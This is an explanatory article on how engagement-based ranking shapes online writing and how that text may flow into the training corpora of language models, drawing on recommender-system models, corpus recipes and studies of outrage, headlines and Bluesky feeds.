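# Engagement-optimized content in the training data of future AI models

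## How online text becomes training data

Engagement-optimized content is writing, video or other material made to draw measurable reactions from an audience, such as clicks, likes, replies or viewing time. Much of what people publish online competes for these reactions, because many platforms show content to more people when it gets them. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from very large collections of text, most of which comes from the public web. Competition for attention has shaped some of that text. People then publish what the models write, and developers may train later models on it.

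The worry is that this cycle pulls models toward attention-grabbing content and away from what people would, on reflection, want them to learn from. Whether it does depends on several separate steps between a popular post and a chatbot's answer.

### Engagement and considered values

Engagement means measured reactions to content, such as clicks, likes, shares, replies and watch time. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) defines it more narrowly, as behaviors that arise in the normal use of a platform and that somebody thinks correlate with value to the user, the platform or another party.

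Engagement-based ranking orders content by the engagement a platform predicts for it. In the typical design that Stray and colleagues describe, moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules. A fast program then narrows a pool of perhaps billions of items to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. A ranking model scores each candidate, and a last pass often reshuffles the top ones for variety. The score usually combines the probabilities of several reactions, each with its own weight, and other signals such as the credibility of the source.

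Suppose a home baker opens an app, and the posts it could show include two about sourdough. The first explains why loaves come out dense and how to tell which cause applies. The second begins "I threw out my starter after learning this." The platform gives a click 1 point, a share 5 and a reply 10. For the first post, it predicts a 4 percent chance of a click, 1 percent of a share and 0.5 percent of a reply, for a score of 0.04 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.14. For the second, it predicts 12 percent, 0.5 percent and 2 percent, for a score of 0.12 + 0.025 + 0.20 = 0.345, so the second post ranks higher. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is typical. The second post's opening line is a hook, a feature that raises engagement without making the content more useful to the reader.

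Later that evening, a friend who has just taken up baking asks the same baker which post to read. The baker has now read both and recommends the explainer, not the post they clicked on earlier. The recommendation reflects the baker's considered values, meaning what people endorse after information and reflection rather than what they react to in the moment.

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, list ordinary cases in which engagement may not reflect what a user values: replying to a post out of anger, clicking on an item to find out more about it, or watching addictive videos out of temptation. They still treat engagement as evidence of value, with an explicit like being stronger evidence than a click. People can also value unserious content on reflection, such as an evening of cat videos.

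*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) argues that engagement signals, which drive most feeds in place of any explicit value system, may favor particular values, especially individualistic ones. Ranking by engagement may therefore not be neutral, even though the platform only counts what users do.

### What a model takes from its corpus

A language model processes and predicts text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Its training corpus is the text its developer trains it on. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model receives a stretch of the corpus and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token, and adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly so that the penalty would have been smaller. It repeats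 this over trillions of tokens.

The training procedure does not distinguish true statements from false ones or good prose from bad. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the corpus. If "The results were" is followed by "mixed" 70 times in 100 and by "shocking" the other 30, the model minimizes its penalty, given only those words, by assigning a probability of 0.7 to "mixed" and 0.3 to "shocking". If tabloid stories replace some of the research summaries in the corpus, the probability of "shocking" rises.

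A model's style, knowledge and apparent opinions all come from its training data. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, describes a model's "knowledge" as bounded by that data. When someone asks a freshly pretrained model whether a city should build more housing, it produces the kind of text that its corpus makes likely after such a question. The answer therefore depends on who wrote a lot about housing, and those people may not resemble the public.

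A kind of text can have much more or less influence on a model's output than its share of the corpus suggests, because the model also uses the context. Suppose that 100,000 pages in a corpus of a million are full of hooks, and that the words "The truth about sugar" open one in 1,000 of those pages and one in 100,000 of the rest. The phrase then opens 100 hook-heavy pages and 9 others. A model that has learned these frequencies will continue the phrase in the style of a hook-heavy page about 92 percent of the time, although such pages are only a tenth of the corpus. The same pages would have almost no effect on how the model continues the opening of a chemistry paper.

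Developers usually keep training a model after one pass over its first corpus. In continual pretraining, they resume next-token training on new text, for instance to add recent documents or to specialize the model in medicine. Researchers can also use this method to test how one kind of text affects a model, with fairly little compute because they don't have to train a model from scratch.

Post-training then turns a predictor of text into an assistant. The developer trains the model on example answers, on pairs of answers with one marked as better, or on tasks where a program scores the attempt. This stage can suppress or strengthen habits the model picked up in pretraining, so a chatbot pretrained on text full of hooks doesn't necessarily write them.

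### Where the text comes from

The public web is the largest source of text for training language models, according to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026). Much of this text reaches developers through Common Crawl, a nonprofit that uses a program called a crawler to visit web pages and save copies. It publishes the copies as an open archive almost every month. Common Crawl reports that its November 2026 archive holds 2.2 billion pages. Its February 2026 archive covers 37.1 million registered domains and includes 626 million addresses that the crawler had never visited before (Common Crawl, *February 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026).

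Few developers publish the full recipe of a corpus. The Allen Institute for AI did so for its Olmo 3 models, and *Olmo 3* (2025) gives these amounts for the pretraining stage:

| Kind of text | Tokens available | Tokens in the final mix | Share of the final mix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web pages from Common Crawl | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% |
| Academic documents (PDF) | 972 billion | 805 billion | 13.6% |
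| Code from GitHub | 137 billion | 409 billion | 6.9% |
| Web pages with mathematics | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 2.6% |
| Research papers with their LaTeX source | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 0.9% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.04% |

The mathematical pages also come from Common Crawl, bringing its share to nearly four fifths. The developers used a little over half of the web text and about three times the available amount of code, so the model was trained on some of the code more than once. To set the proportions, they trained many small models on different mixtures, measured each on a set of test tasks, and calculated which mixture should do best. Developers therefore choose how much of each kind of text a model is trained on, and in this case they chose based on test performance. Neither engagement nor anyone's considered values entered the calculation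 directly.

Other corpora have a similar makeup. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes about 10.6 trillion tokens in three broad categories: web and general knowledge, source code, and mathematics. Some of the code is synthetic, meaning software generated it, so developers can also add machine-written text to a corpus on purpose. Digitized books are another common source, and *From Tokens To Agents* gives the public-domain library Project Gutenberg as an example. Anthropic's *model training notice* lists public web pages and datasets that the company buys, licenses or finds openly available. Some of these datasets may include physical texts.

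Licensed platform data is a smaller source. Fischer (2026), in *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search*, reports that Reddit, a forum site whose users vote posts up and down, holds more than 27 billion posts and comments. Reddit announced an expanded partnership with Google in 2024, reportedly worth $60 million a year, and a similar one with OpenAI. In October 2026 it said it would move to a mostly logged-in service, partly to stop unauthorized copying, while continuing to license its content. Advertising brings in 94.7 percent of its revenue, and its chief operating officer told Fischer that logged-in users engage about five times as much as others. Reddit thus profits from engagement and also sells AI developers access to posts that engagement helped to sort.

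These sources differ in how much pressure platforms put on them. Forum threads and social media posts are the most exposed, since votes and feeds determine within hours who sees them. Ordinary web pages come next. Many depend on visitors from feeds, and many on visitors from search engines. The pressure from search is different because a search starts from a query, so a page stuffed with search terms doesn't need a hook. Some site owners now write with the training corpus in mind. Common Crawl offers marketers a free guide on how "to stay visible in the crawl that trains them."

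Books, research papers, code and encyclopedia articles are less exposed to engagement optimization. Editors, reviewers, buyers or other programmers select them, and much of the material predates ranked feeds. They can still be affected, for example when a scholar chooses a title because it will spread widely on social media.

Anthropic says its crawler does not open password-protected pages. If other crawlers follow the same rule, some of the most heavily ranked text on the internet stays out of training data unless the platform shows it publicly or licenses it.

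It is hard to find out how much platform text the leading commercial models learn from. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and enforcement began on August 2, 2026. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group, grades these summaries. Its *GPAI Training Transparency* counts 80 of them and gives those for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 a D+ for usefulness. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that most providers mention Common Crawl without giving the version, and that no provider had named the specific websites it crawls. In the summary for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic (2026) gives a collection period of March 2024 to July 2026 and says that its crawlers may encounter "most forms of publicly available online data," which is not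 enough to work out the share of forum posts. The most reliable figures on training corpora therefore come from open projects like Olmo, and the largest commercial models may use quite different mixes.

### The loop, link by link

Ranking, writing, crawling and training can form a loop:

1. A platform ranks content by predicted engagement, and the items at the top gain readers, income or standing.
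2. Writers notice what does well and adapt, whether they write by themselves or with an AI system.
3. Crawlers copy pages, and quality filters, the rules or classifiers that decide which crawled pages enter the corpus, throw many of them out.
4. A developer trains a model on the text that remains.
5. People and automated accounts post the model's output, platforms rank it next to everything else, and the process returns to the first link.

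Part of the fifth link is in place, since Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24 percent of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. That figure doesn't measure how many of those pages passed through a ranked feed. The distinction matters because, even without ranking, repeated training on model output can cause model collapse, a loss of quality or variety that affects rare cases first.

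Each step can amplify or weaken the effect of the one before it. Suppose writers adapt so strongly that hook-heavy pages rise from 10 to 20 percent of the web. If a quality filter keeps these pages half as often as others, they make up 11 percent of the corpus, close to their original share of the web. If it keeps them twice as often, they make up a third. The developer can then raise or lower their weight in the training mix, and post-training can alter their effect on the model's behavior.

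The time span of the data also affects how strongly recent changes in writing show up in it. The web text for Olmo 3 comes from 104 crawls that end in December 2024, so years of older pages diluted any recent change. A developer who runs continual pretraining on last month's posts would dilute such changes much less.

For these reasons, evidence about one link does not establish how the whole loop works. An experiment in which writers chase likes does not test whether their posts would get past a filter. If a model deteriorates after training only on viral posts, that result is weak evidence about training on a corpus in which such posts are one page in fifty.

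## Why ranking by engagement changes what creators make

Platforms that rank by engagement infer what people want from what they do. When someone watches ten videos in a row, the platform concludes that they liked the videos and looks for similar ones. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares this to a party host who sees an empty bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest who emptied the bowl may have loved the chips, or may have hoped that the host would take the bowl away.

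### Impulse and judgment

Kleinberg and colleagues turn the comparison into a model of a person scrolling through a feed. Each item appeals to the person's impulses with probability p, and in that case they go on to the next item without deciding to. Otherwise they think about whether to stay. On reflection, each item is worth v to them on average until they have had enough, and after each item there is a probability q that they still want more. The time an item takes would be worth W to them elsewhere. Over many visits, the averages are:

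- Session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)
- Benefit to the person = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the items the person wanted to see and the second covers the extra items they viewed on impulse. Someone who expects a negative benefit doesn't open the app.

Suppose v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.9. If nothing appeals to impulse (p = 0), the average session lasts 10 items and its benefit is 5. If the platform then finds content that holds people's interest for longer, raising q to about 0.93, sessions grow to 14 items and the benefit rises to 7. If it instead finds content that is harder to put down, raising p to 0.8, sessions also grow to 14 items, but the benefit falls to 1. A platform that measures only session length cannot tell these cases apart.

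If p rises further, to 0.83, sessions reach 15 items and the benefit falls to zero. Beyond that point the person quits. So when the platform can vary only how hard its content is to put down, the setting with the most engagement leaves the user with no benefit, even though the platform's only goal in the model is to make its users happy. Content that appeals to impulse can also be more enjoyable on reflection, in which case engagement and benefit rise together up to a point.

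Platforms lose information when they add different reactions together. In *Clickbait vs. Quality*, Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024) note that Twitter counted a retweet with an added comment, which may be angry, the same as a plain retweet. Arguments may also have helped posts on r/popular, Reddit's trending feed. For *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media*, Chan, Choi and colleagues (2025) recorded this feed every two minutes for 11 months. Posts with twice as many comments had 92 percent higher odds of still being in the top 50 at the next recording. Posts with twice the share of comments that were toxic or removed through moderation had 3 percent higher odds of staying in the top 50 and 17 percent higher odds of staying in the top 10. These are correlations, so Reddit's formula may not reward such comments directly.

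A post's engagement count also depends partly on where the platform ranked it. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Choi and colleagues (2025) showed 585 people the same Reddit posts in different orders. Moving a post from the top to places 6 to 10 cut the odds that someone would pick it by about 40 percent, but did not change ratings of its quality.

### What Twitter's ranking amplified

To find out how far engagement departs from what people say they want, researchers have to ask them about the posts the algorithm ranked. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, did this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first 10 tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each person, and hid them during collection. The researchers also collected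 the 10 most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated both sets, mixed together in random order, on the author's emotions, their own emotions, and whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. For political tweets, they also rated the ideological leaning, any hostility toward the other side, and how the tweet made them feel about each side.

The comparison with recent tweets from followed accounts matters because an angry feed might only reflect a user's choice to follow angry accounts. The table shows the difference the algorithm made, in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much the ratings of the chronological tweets varied.

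| Rating | Engagement-based minus chronological |
| --- | --- |
| Author's anger, all tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Author's anger, political tweets | +0.75 SD |
| Author's anxiety | +0.23 SD |
| Author's sadness | +0.22 SD |
| Partisanship | +0.24 SD |
| Hostility toward the other political side | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 SD |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 SD |
| Reader's view of the opposing side | −0.17 SD |
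| Reader's view of their own side | +0.08 SD |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 SD |

Overall, people slightly preferred the algorithm's choices to the chronological ones. For political tweets they preferred the chronological ones, although Twitter's internal experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform. Labels from GPT-4 agreed with the readers' judgments about the tweets themselves.

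Milli and colleagues then tried ranking by stated preference, or what people say they want to see. They scored each of a person's roughly 20 tweets 1 for "yes," 0 for "indifferent" or −1 for "no," and kept the top 10. This feed contained more happiness and less anger, sadness, anxiety and partisanship than the engagement-based one. But it was less partisan mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. It also removed attacks on the reader's own side while leaving attacks on the opposing side about as common as before. Breaking ties in favor of less hostile tweets avoided most of this problem.

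The pool held only twenty tweets, and the engagement algorithm had already picked about half of them, so it may have included few civil tweets from the other side. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. The results still show a gap between engagement and endorsement that people's choices of whom to follow don't explain.

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), a later study of X, formerly Twitter, points to replies as a possible cause. The researchers asked 715 American users about their basic values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. Posts from followed accounts matched users' own values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values the algorithm amplified correlated negatively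 with users' own (−0.15). This mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive.

People mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values. The posts they replied to matched much less well, and Democrats tended to reply to posts that went against their values. X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so confrontational replies could lead the algorithm to show people more of what they object to. Epstein and colleagues did not test this explanation causally, and their data on individual reactions cover only 961 events from 149 people.

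### The quality-and-hooks game

The audits compare ways of ranking posts that already exist, but ranking also gives creators a reason to write different posts. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) found that Twitter's ranking reduced the visibility of tweets with no likes by 88 percent. The researchers counted likes weeks after publication, so part of this figure may come from tweets that got no likes because few people saw them. Either way, a creator who wants an audience has good reason to provoke some reaction.

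Immorlica and colleagues study this incentive as a game. Each creator makes one item and chooses its quality, x, and its number of hooks, h. Quality takes a lot of work, such as checking facts, while a hook may take only a few sensational words. Both raise engagement, but quality makes the item more useful to the reader and hooks make it less useful. A reader leaves if the item's utility to them is below zero.

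When a reader arrives, the platform recommends the item from creator i*, where

i* = argmaxᵢ M(xᵢ, hᵢ) · 1[u(xᵢ, hᵢ) ≥ 0]

Here M is engagement, u is the reader's utility, and the bracketed condition counts as 1 if it holds and 0 if not. In words, the platform picks the most engaging item among those that the reader would accept. Being recommended is worth 1 to a creator, who pays the cost c whether or not anyone reads the item. Creator i's payoff is therefore

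Uᵢ = P(i* = i) − c(xᵢ, hᵢ)

In the simplest version of the model, an item with quality x and hooks h gets engagement M = x + h, gives the reader utility u = x − h/t + α, and takes the creator effort c = x + γh. Here t is the reader's tolerance for hooks, α is the utility of an item that took no effort, and γ is the effort hooks take relative to quality. Immorlica and colleagues assume that γ is below 1, so raising engagement takes less effort with hooks than with quality.

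Take t = 1, α = 0 and γ = 0.2. A creator has an item with 0.3 of quality and 0.3 of hooks, and a rival's item has an engagement of 0.7. The creator can get ahead of the rival by raising engagement to 0.8:

| Version of the item | Quality | Hooks | Engagement | Cost | Reader's utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0 |
| More hooks | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 | −0.2 |
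| More quality | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.2 |
| More of both | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0 |

Adding only hooks takes the least effort, but the reader would leave, so the platform doesn't recommend that version. Adding only quality works but takes more effort than adding both. The creator therefore adds some quality, mainly because it lets them add hooks without losing the reader. More generally, if all readers have the same tolerance for hooks and hooks take some effort to add, items with more hooks also have at least as much quality. Selecting the best items for training data would then also select those with the most hooks.

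### Costlier hooks and random recommendations

No creator in this game can settle on one level of effort, because a rival could win by going slightly higher. In equilibrium, where no creator gains by changing strategy alone, each chooses a level at random from a range. With two creators, t = 1 and α = 0, each makes an item with equal amounts of quality and hooks, and picks that amount at random between 0 and 1/(1 + γ). The platform recommends the more engaging item, whose average quality is (2/3)/(1 + γ).

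If hooks are free, this average is 0.67. If they cost half as much as quality, it falls to 0.44. Creators still need hooks to compete, and a recommendation is still worth only 1, so when hooks cost more, creators have less to spend on quality.

Immorlica and colleagues suggest that platforms could therefore raise quality by publishing their ranking formulas, which would save creators the effort of working out which tricks succeed. In this example, however, readers would gain nothing, because hooks increase along with quality, and the reader's utility stays at zero as long as hooks take less effort to produce than quality. If γ rose above 1, creators would drop hooks entirely, and average quality and the reader's utility would both be 0.67.

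Engagement ranking can leave readers worse off than random recommendation, even though random recommendation gives creators no reason to invest in quality. Suppose effortless content has some value to readers, with α = 0.5, and keep t = 1 and γ = 0.2. Under random recommendation, effort doesn't improve a creator's chances of being recommended, so creators make plain items and readers get a utility of 0.5. Under engagement ranking, two competing creators add hooks until the reader's average utility falls to about 0.002.

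These comparisons assume that all readers tolerate hooks equally. When tolerance varies, engagement ranking can do better or worse than random recommendation, depending on how much readers differ. If there are many groups with very different tolerances, a creator can realistically aim at only one of them and has little to gain from improving quality. Engagement ranking can then produce less engagement than ranking by quality would, even if hooks take no effort to add. A platform that could measure quality might therefore earn more by ranking for it.

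Immorlica and colleagues looked for the predicted link between quality and hooks in the Twitter audit's survey data, using likes as a proxy for quality and the author's perceived anger as a proxy for hooks. The rank correlation was 0.13 in the engagement-based feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. For political tweets it was 0.09 and 0.14, respectively, and for other tweets 0.05 and practically zero.

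This only weakly supports the game. The correlations are small, and likes are themselves a form of engagement, so the same pattern would appear if anger attracted likes and creators never thought about quality. Most other emotions in the survey, including positive ones, also correlated with more likes.

### When the assumptions change

The game assumes that readers know before reading whether an item is worth their time. This assumption keeps quality from disappearing, because a creator who adds hooks without quality loses the reader. But clickbait often works because people can't tell in advance what they will get.

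Chujyo, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *An attention economy model of co-evolution between content quality and audience selectivity*, let readers either choose carefully, at a cost, or read whatever comes. Creators earn the same for every view and choose between high and low effort. Choosing carefully can pay only if

mσ(1 − σ)b > c

where m is the number of items, σ is the share of them that a reader has time for, b is the extra benefit of a good item over a poor one, and c is the cost of choosing. The left side is the most that a reader can gain by being careful. With 20 items, time for half of them and b = 1, it equals 5. If choosing carefully costs 10, nobody does it, and high-effort items die out however much creators earn per view.

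High-effort items can survive if b is 3 and the cost of choosing carefully is only 2. In one example with 100 readers, where making a high-effort item costs as much as two views earn, about 93 percent of items are high-effort although only about 4 percent of readers choose carefully, so a few careful readers can sustain quality for everyone. The system still collapses if it starts with almost no careful readers and almost no high-effort items.

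Another assumption is that the platform recommends a single item per visit. Immorlica and colleagues show that their main results also hold for a stream of videos, where content that is hard to put down plays the role of hooks. But people may put up with a bad item in a feed that they like as a whole. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026) studies such a feed, with creators who differ in ability. In the model, a platform that maximizes advertising revenue recommends some items that are worth less to viewers than the attention they take, because exposure motivates creators to make better content, which attracts more attention. The platform gives no exposure to creators below a certain ability. When advertising earns more per view, the platform relies more on paying able creators, and its recommendations become more relevant to viewers.

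This model suggests that ranking affects who creates as well as what they make. It doesn't include hooks, so it doesn't show whether differences in ability would weaken the link between hooks and quality.

Creators can also benefit from one another's work. *Content Creation with Spillovers* (2026) models this case, for example when a post's quality depends partly on language models trained on other people's content. The platform in this model can measure a post's quality but not the effort behind it, so a simple reward for quality could go to people who mostly draw on others' effort.

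Finally, a platform cares most about the posts it shows, while a crawler may copy the rest as well. Golrezaei, Hajiaghayi and Shin (2026), in *Optimal Contest Beyond Convexity*, show that these can call for different ranking rules, even when creators are identical and compete only on quality. To maximize the average quality of what users see, the platform should recommend only the best post. To maximize the average quality of everything posted, it should give equal exposure to all posts except the worst, provided that each improvement costs more than the last. With three creators and a cost equal to the square of quality, their formulas give these averages:

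| Ranking rule | Quality of posts shown | Quality of all posts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Show only the best post | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Show the best two equally often | 0.62 | 0.56 |

In this example, the rule that serves users best leaves a crawler with slightly worse text.

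## Evidence that writers adapt to what gets ranked

The quality-and-hooks game assumes that creators learn what earns attention and then make more of it. Psychologists have tested this in experiments where people choose what to post and then see how many likes they get. Studies of real platforms cover far more people and text, but it is harder to tell from them why the writing changed.

### Likes and moral outrage

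Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, studied how people learn to express moral outrage. They define it as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived moral violation, along with blame or a wish to punish. They distinguish two ways of learning to express it. In reinforcement learning, someone posts an angry tweet, gets more likes than usual and posts another. In norm learning, someone sees that the people around them are angry and joins in, without needing likes.

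In the first of two experiments, 120 people joined a simulated Twitter network. The researchers randomly assigned them to scroll through either 12 neutral political tweets or 12 tweets, nine of which expressed outrage. Everyone then chose 30 times between an outraged tweet and a neutral one to "post," with an incentive to collect as many likes as possible. In both groups, the outraged tweets got more likes on average.

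People made their first choice before receiving any likes, so a difference between the groups at that point had to come from the tweets they had seen. Those who had seen the outraged feed chose the outraged tweet by odds of about 5 to 1, while those who had seen the neutral feed chose the neutral tweet by odds of 1.7 to 1. The likes then moved both groups toward outrage over the later trials, and the group that had started with the neutral feed moved faster (an odds ratio of 1.10, against 1.04 for the other group).

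In the second experiment, with another 120 people, tweets that matched the norm in a person's feed got more likes. People who had seen neutral tweets and got more likes for neutral tweets learned to choose them more often. This suggests that likes teach people to post whatever their audience rewards, whether or not it expresses outrage.

Random assignment makes this good evidence that both kinds of learning can change what people post. However, the participants picked from ready-made tweets, had a reason to maximize likes and were told to work out the network's tastes. Real users write their own posts and have other aims.

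To study real users, Brady and colleagues collected 12.7 million tweets from the histories of 7,331 people. About half of these people had tweeted about the 2018 hearings for Brett Kavanaugh, a nominee to the US Supreme Court. The rest had tweeted about the forcible removal of a passenger from a United Airlines plane in 2017 and were generally less political. A classifier trained on 26,000 labeled tweets identified outrage. The researchers then tested whether likes and shares for a person's outraged tweets on one day predicted how much outrage they expressed the next. People tweet more of everything after a day when their tweets get many likes and shares, so the analysis adjusted for feedback on their other tweets. It also adjusted for how often they tweeted, how many followers they had, and their outrage over the past week.

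When feedback for Twitter users' outrage doubled, they expressed 2 to 3 percent more outrage the next day. Brady and colleagues argue that this effect can add up over time and across a network. They also argue that it may have been larger when these users were new to Twitter, since it was weaker in people with longer histories. Unexpectedly high feedback predicted more outrage in both groups of users, while unexpectedly low feedback predicted less in only one. If that pattern is real, getting likes may increase outrage more reliably than not getting them reduces it.

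Measuring outrage across the users' networks, which contained more than 27 million accounts, would have taken too much computing, so the researchers used the ideological extremity of those accounts as a stand-in. Users in more extreme networks expressed more outrage than their own ideology predicted, and their outrage depended less on likes. This fits the experiments, but angry people may also seek out extreme networks.

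A later replication supports one premise of this account, that outrage gets rewarded. *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* (Brady, Wills and colleagues, 2017) found that moral and emotional language spreads further. In 2025 a preregistered replication and meta-analysis, also led by Brady, put the difference at about 13 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 6 to 20 percent. It measured how audiences respond to such language but didn't test whether writers learn from that response.

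None of these studies observed how Twitter ranked the tweets, but ranking could act through both kinds of learning. Milli and colleagues' audit found that Twitter's engagement-based feed showed angrier posts than the chronological one. Such a feed gives angry posts a larger audience, and so more chances to be liked. It also makes anger look more common than it is among the accounts a person follows.

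### What clicks do to headlines

Headlines allow a cleaner test of what readers reward, because an editor can put several of them on the same story. Editors at Upworthy, a website founded in 2012 that became famous for clickbait, commonly drafted 25 headlines for a story, picked the most promising ones and showed them to visitors at random.

*Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) drew on records of 22,743 of these tests and analyzed the 12,448 that met its criteria. Those tests covered 53,699 headlines, shown more than 205 million times. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3 percent and each positive word lowered it by 1.0 percent. These changes are relative, so one more negative word would raise the average click rate from 1.39 percent to about 1.42 percent.

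Differences within a single test could be much larger. For a story about a little girl and some cartoons, "I Knew Which One She's Pick, But It Still Crushed Me" (the typo is Upworthy's) had a click rate of 1.10 percent, while the least successful of the four headlines had 0.66 percent. An editor who keeps the winner therefore selects for more than negative words, including how curious a headline makes readers about what the girl did.

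Upworthy's editors did not obviously follow the click data on this point. Positive words made up 2.83 percent of the words in their headlines and negative words 2.62 percent. They may have had other aims, or they may not have noticed an effect that took thousands of tests to measure. But even if editors learn nothing from the tests, a site that publishes the winning headline each time will end up with more of whatever gets clicks than its editors' drafts contained.

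If many newsrooms respond to clicks, headlines overall should shift toward the forms that get clicks. *The evolution of online news headlines* (Nickl, Moussaïd and Lorenz-Spreen, 2025) looked for this shift in about 40 million English-language headlines. Roughly 9 million came from *The New York Times*, *The Guardian*, *The Times of India* and ABC News Australia over two decades, and about 30 million came from news sites in 20 countries since 2010. For comparison, the study measured the same features in Upworthy headlines and the titles of scientific preprints.

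News headlines became less like the preprint titles and more like Upworthy's headlines on many features. They grew by about a quarter of a word per year, and more of them contained a verb, a pronoun or a question word such as "why." In 2000, about half of the headlines in *The New York Times* were noun phrases, such as "Second Thoughts on Lighter Sentences for Drug Smugglers," but these became steadily rarer. Headlines also became more negative while preprint titles became more positive, so the shift doesn't simply reflect a change in written English.

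These trends differed little between more and less reliable outlets, but the comparison left out the least reliable ones. They also appeared within separate sections of *The New York Times*, so a shift toward gloomier subjects probably doesn't explain all of them. Negative headlines increased more in right-leaning outlets than elsewhere.

Further evidence comes from *Longitudinal analysis of sentiment and emotion in news media headlines* (Rozado, Hughes and Halberstadt, 2022), which used language models to label 23 million headlines from 47 popular US outlets. Between 2000 and 2019, the share of headlines expressing anger rose by 104 percent and the share expressing fear by 150 percent, while the share of neutral headlines fell by 30 percent. Only 18 outlets had enough headlines in every year, but they showed similar trends.

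The emotion labels are rough, since the model's labels matched human labels 39 percent of the time and humans agreed with one another only 36 percent of the time. Random errors largely cancel out over hundreds of thousands of headlines a year, so the direction of the trend is more reliable than the exact percentages.

### Why the trend does not identify its cause

Many things changed in the news business between 2000 and 2020, and a trend over that period reflects all of them. Ranked feeds spread, but so did headline testing, which can reward clickbait on a newspaper's own home page without any outside platform. In Rozado and colleagues' data, negativity grew faster after 2010, which fits the rise of social media but would equally fit anything else that took off around then.

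Space is one rival explanation. A print headline has to fit its column, but a web page has room for a longer one, and editors with more room may write more naturally. Longer headlines also have more places for a verb or a pronoun. Nickl and colleagues didn't adjust for length because the choice of wording also affects length. An editor who chooses a full sentence over a noun phrase ends up with a longer headline. They note, though, that preprint titles can be long and still contain almost no pronouns, and that negativity did not depend on length.

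Journalists' habits are another possible explanation. In an earlier experiment that Nickl and colleagues describe, journalists who rewrote headlines for an online audience made them longer, although length had no effect on clicks. They may have been following a shared idea of what online headlines look like. Writers also copy one another, so a style can spread even if it brings no advantage.

Nickl and colleagues still think adaptation to the online environment is a reasonable reading, because so many features linked to success online rose together. That reading is fair, but the online environment includes cheap space, click counts, imitation and ranking, and the headlines can't show how much each contributed. Comparing outlets that depended on ranked feeds with similar ones that didn't would be more informative.

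### How feeds change their users' language

*Algorithmic Cultivation* (Pal, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a study of Bluesky, comes closer to such a comparison. Bluesky is a social network similar to Twitter that lets independent developers build feeds for users to follow. The study examined three of these feeds: News, which collects posts from news organizations; Science, which collects posts from researchers and science writers; and Blacksky, which centers on Black users.

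For each feed, the researchers identified people who had interacted with it and the date they first did so. They matched these people with users who never interacted with that feed but had similar earlier posts, based on more than 500 measures of activity and language. They then compared how closely each group's later posts resembled the average post in the feed. The table gives the differences between the groups, in standard deviations (SD).

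| Feed | Users who interacted with it | Closer in style | Closer in meaning | Negative emotion words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News | 66,113 | 0.27 SD | 0.40 SD | +28% |
| Blacksky | 94,886 | 0.43 SD | 0.19 SD | +32% |
| Science | 56,355 | 0.33 SD | 0.51 SD | +11% |

Style here means pronouns, tense and function words, which people rarely choose deliberately. Users of all three feeds also used internet slang and "I" less, and "they" more, than the comparison groups did.

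Pal and colleagues then asked which users had moved closest to their feed's language. Reposting, which they consider the most passive way of spreading a feed's content, predicted greater similarity in all three feeds. People who wrote more original posts became more similar to the feed in Blacksky and Science but less similar in News, perhaps because ordinary users don't write like news organizations. In Science, people who quoted or commented more moved away from the feed's language. Likes predicted very little. The data don't record who only read a feed, so the study couldn't measure the effect of reading alone.

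Matching makes this stronger evidence than a simple trend, but it can't rule out a change of interest as the cause. Someone who takes up astronomy may start using the Science feed and writing about telescopes in the same week, and the change in their posts would then be wrongly attributed to the feed. Some users' own posts may also have appeared in the feed that the researchers compared them with. The data end in March 2024, a month after Bluesky opened to the public.

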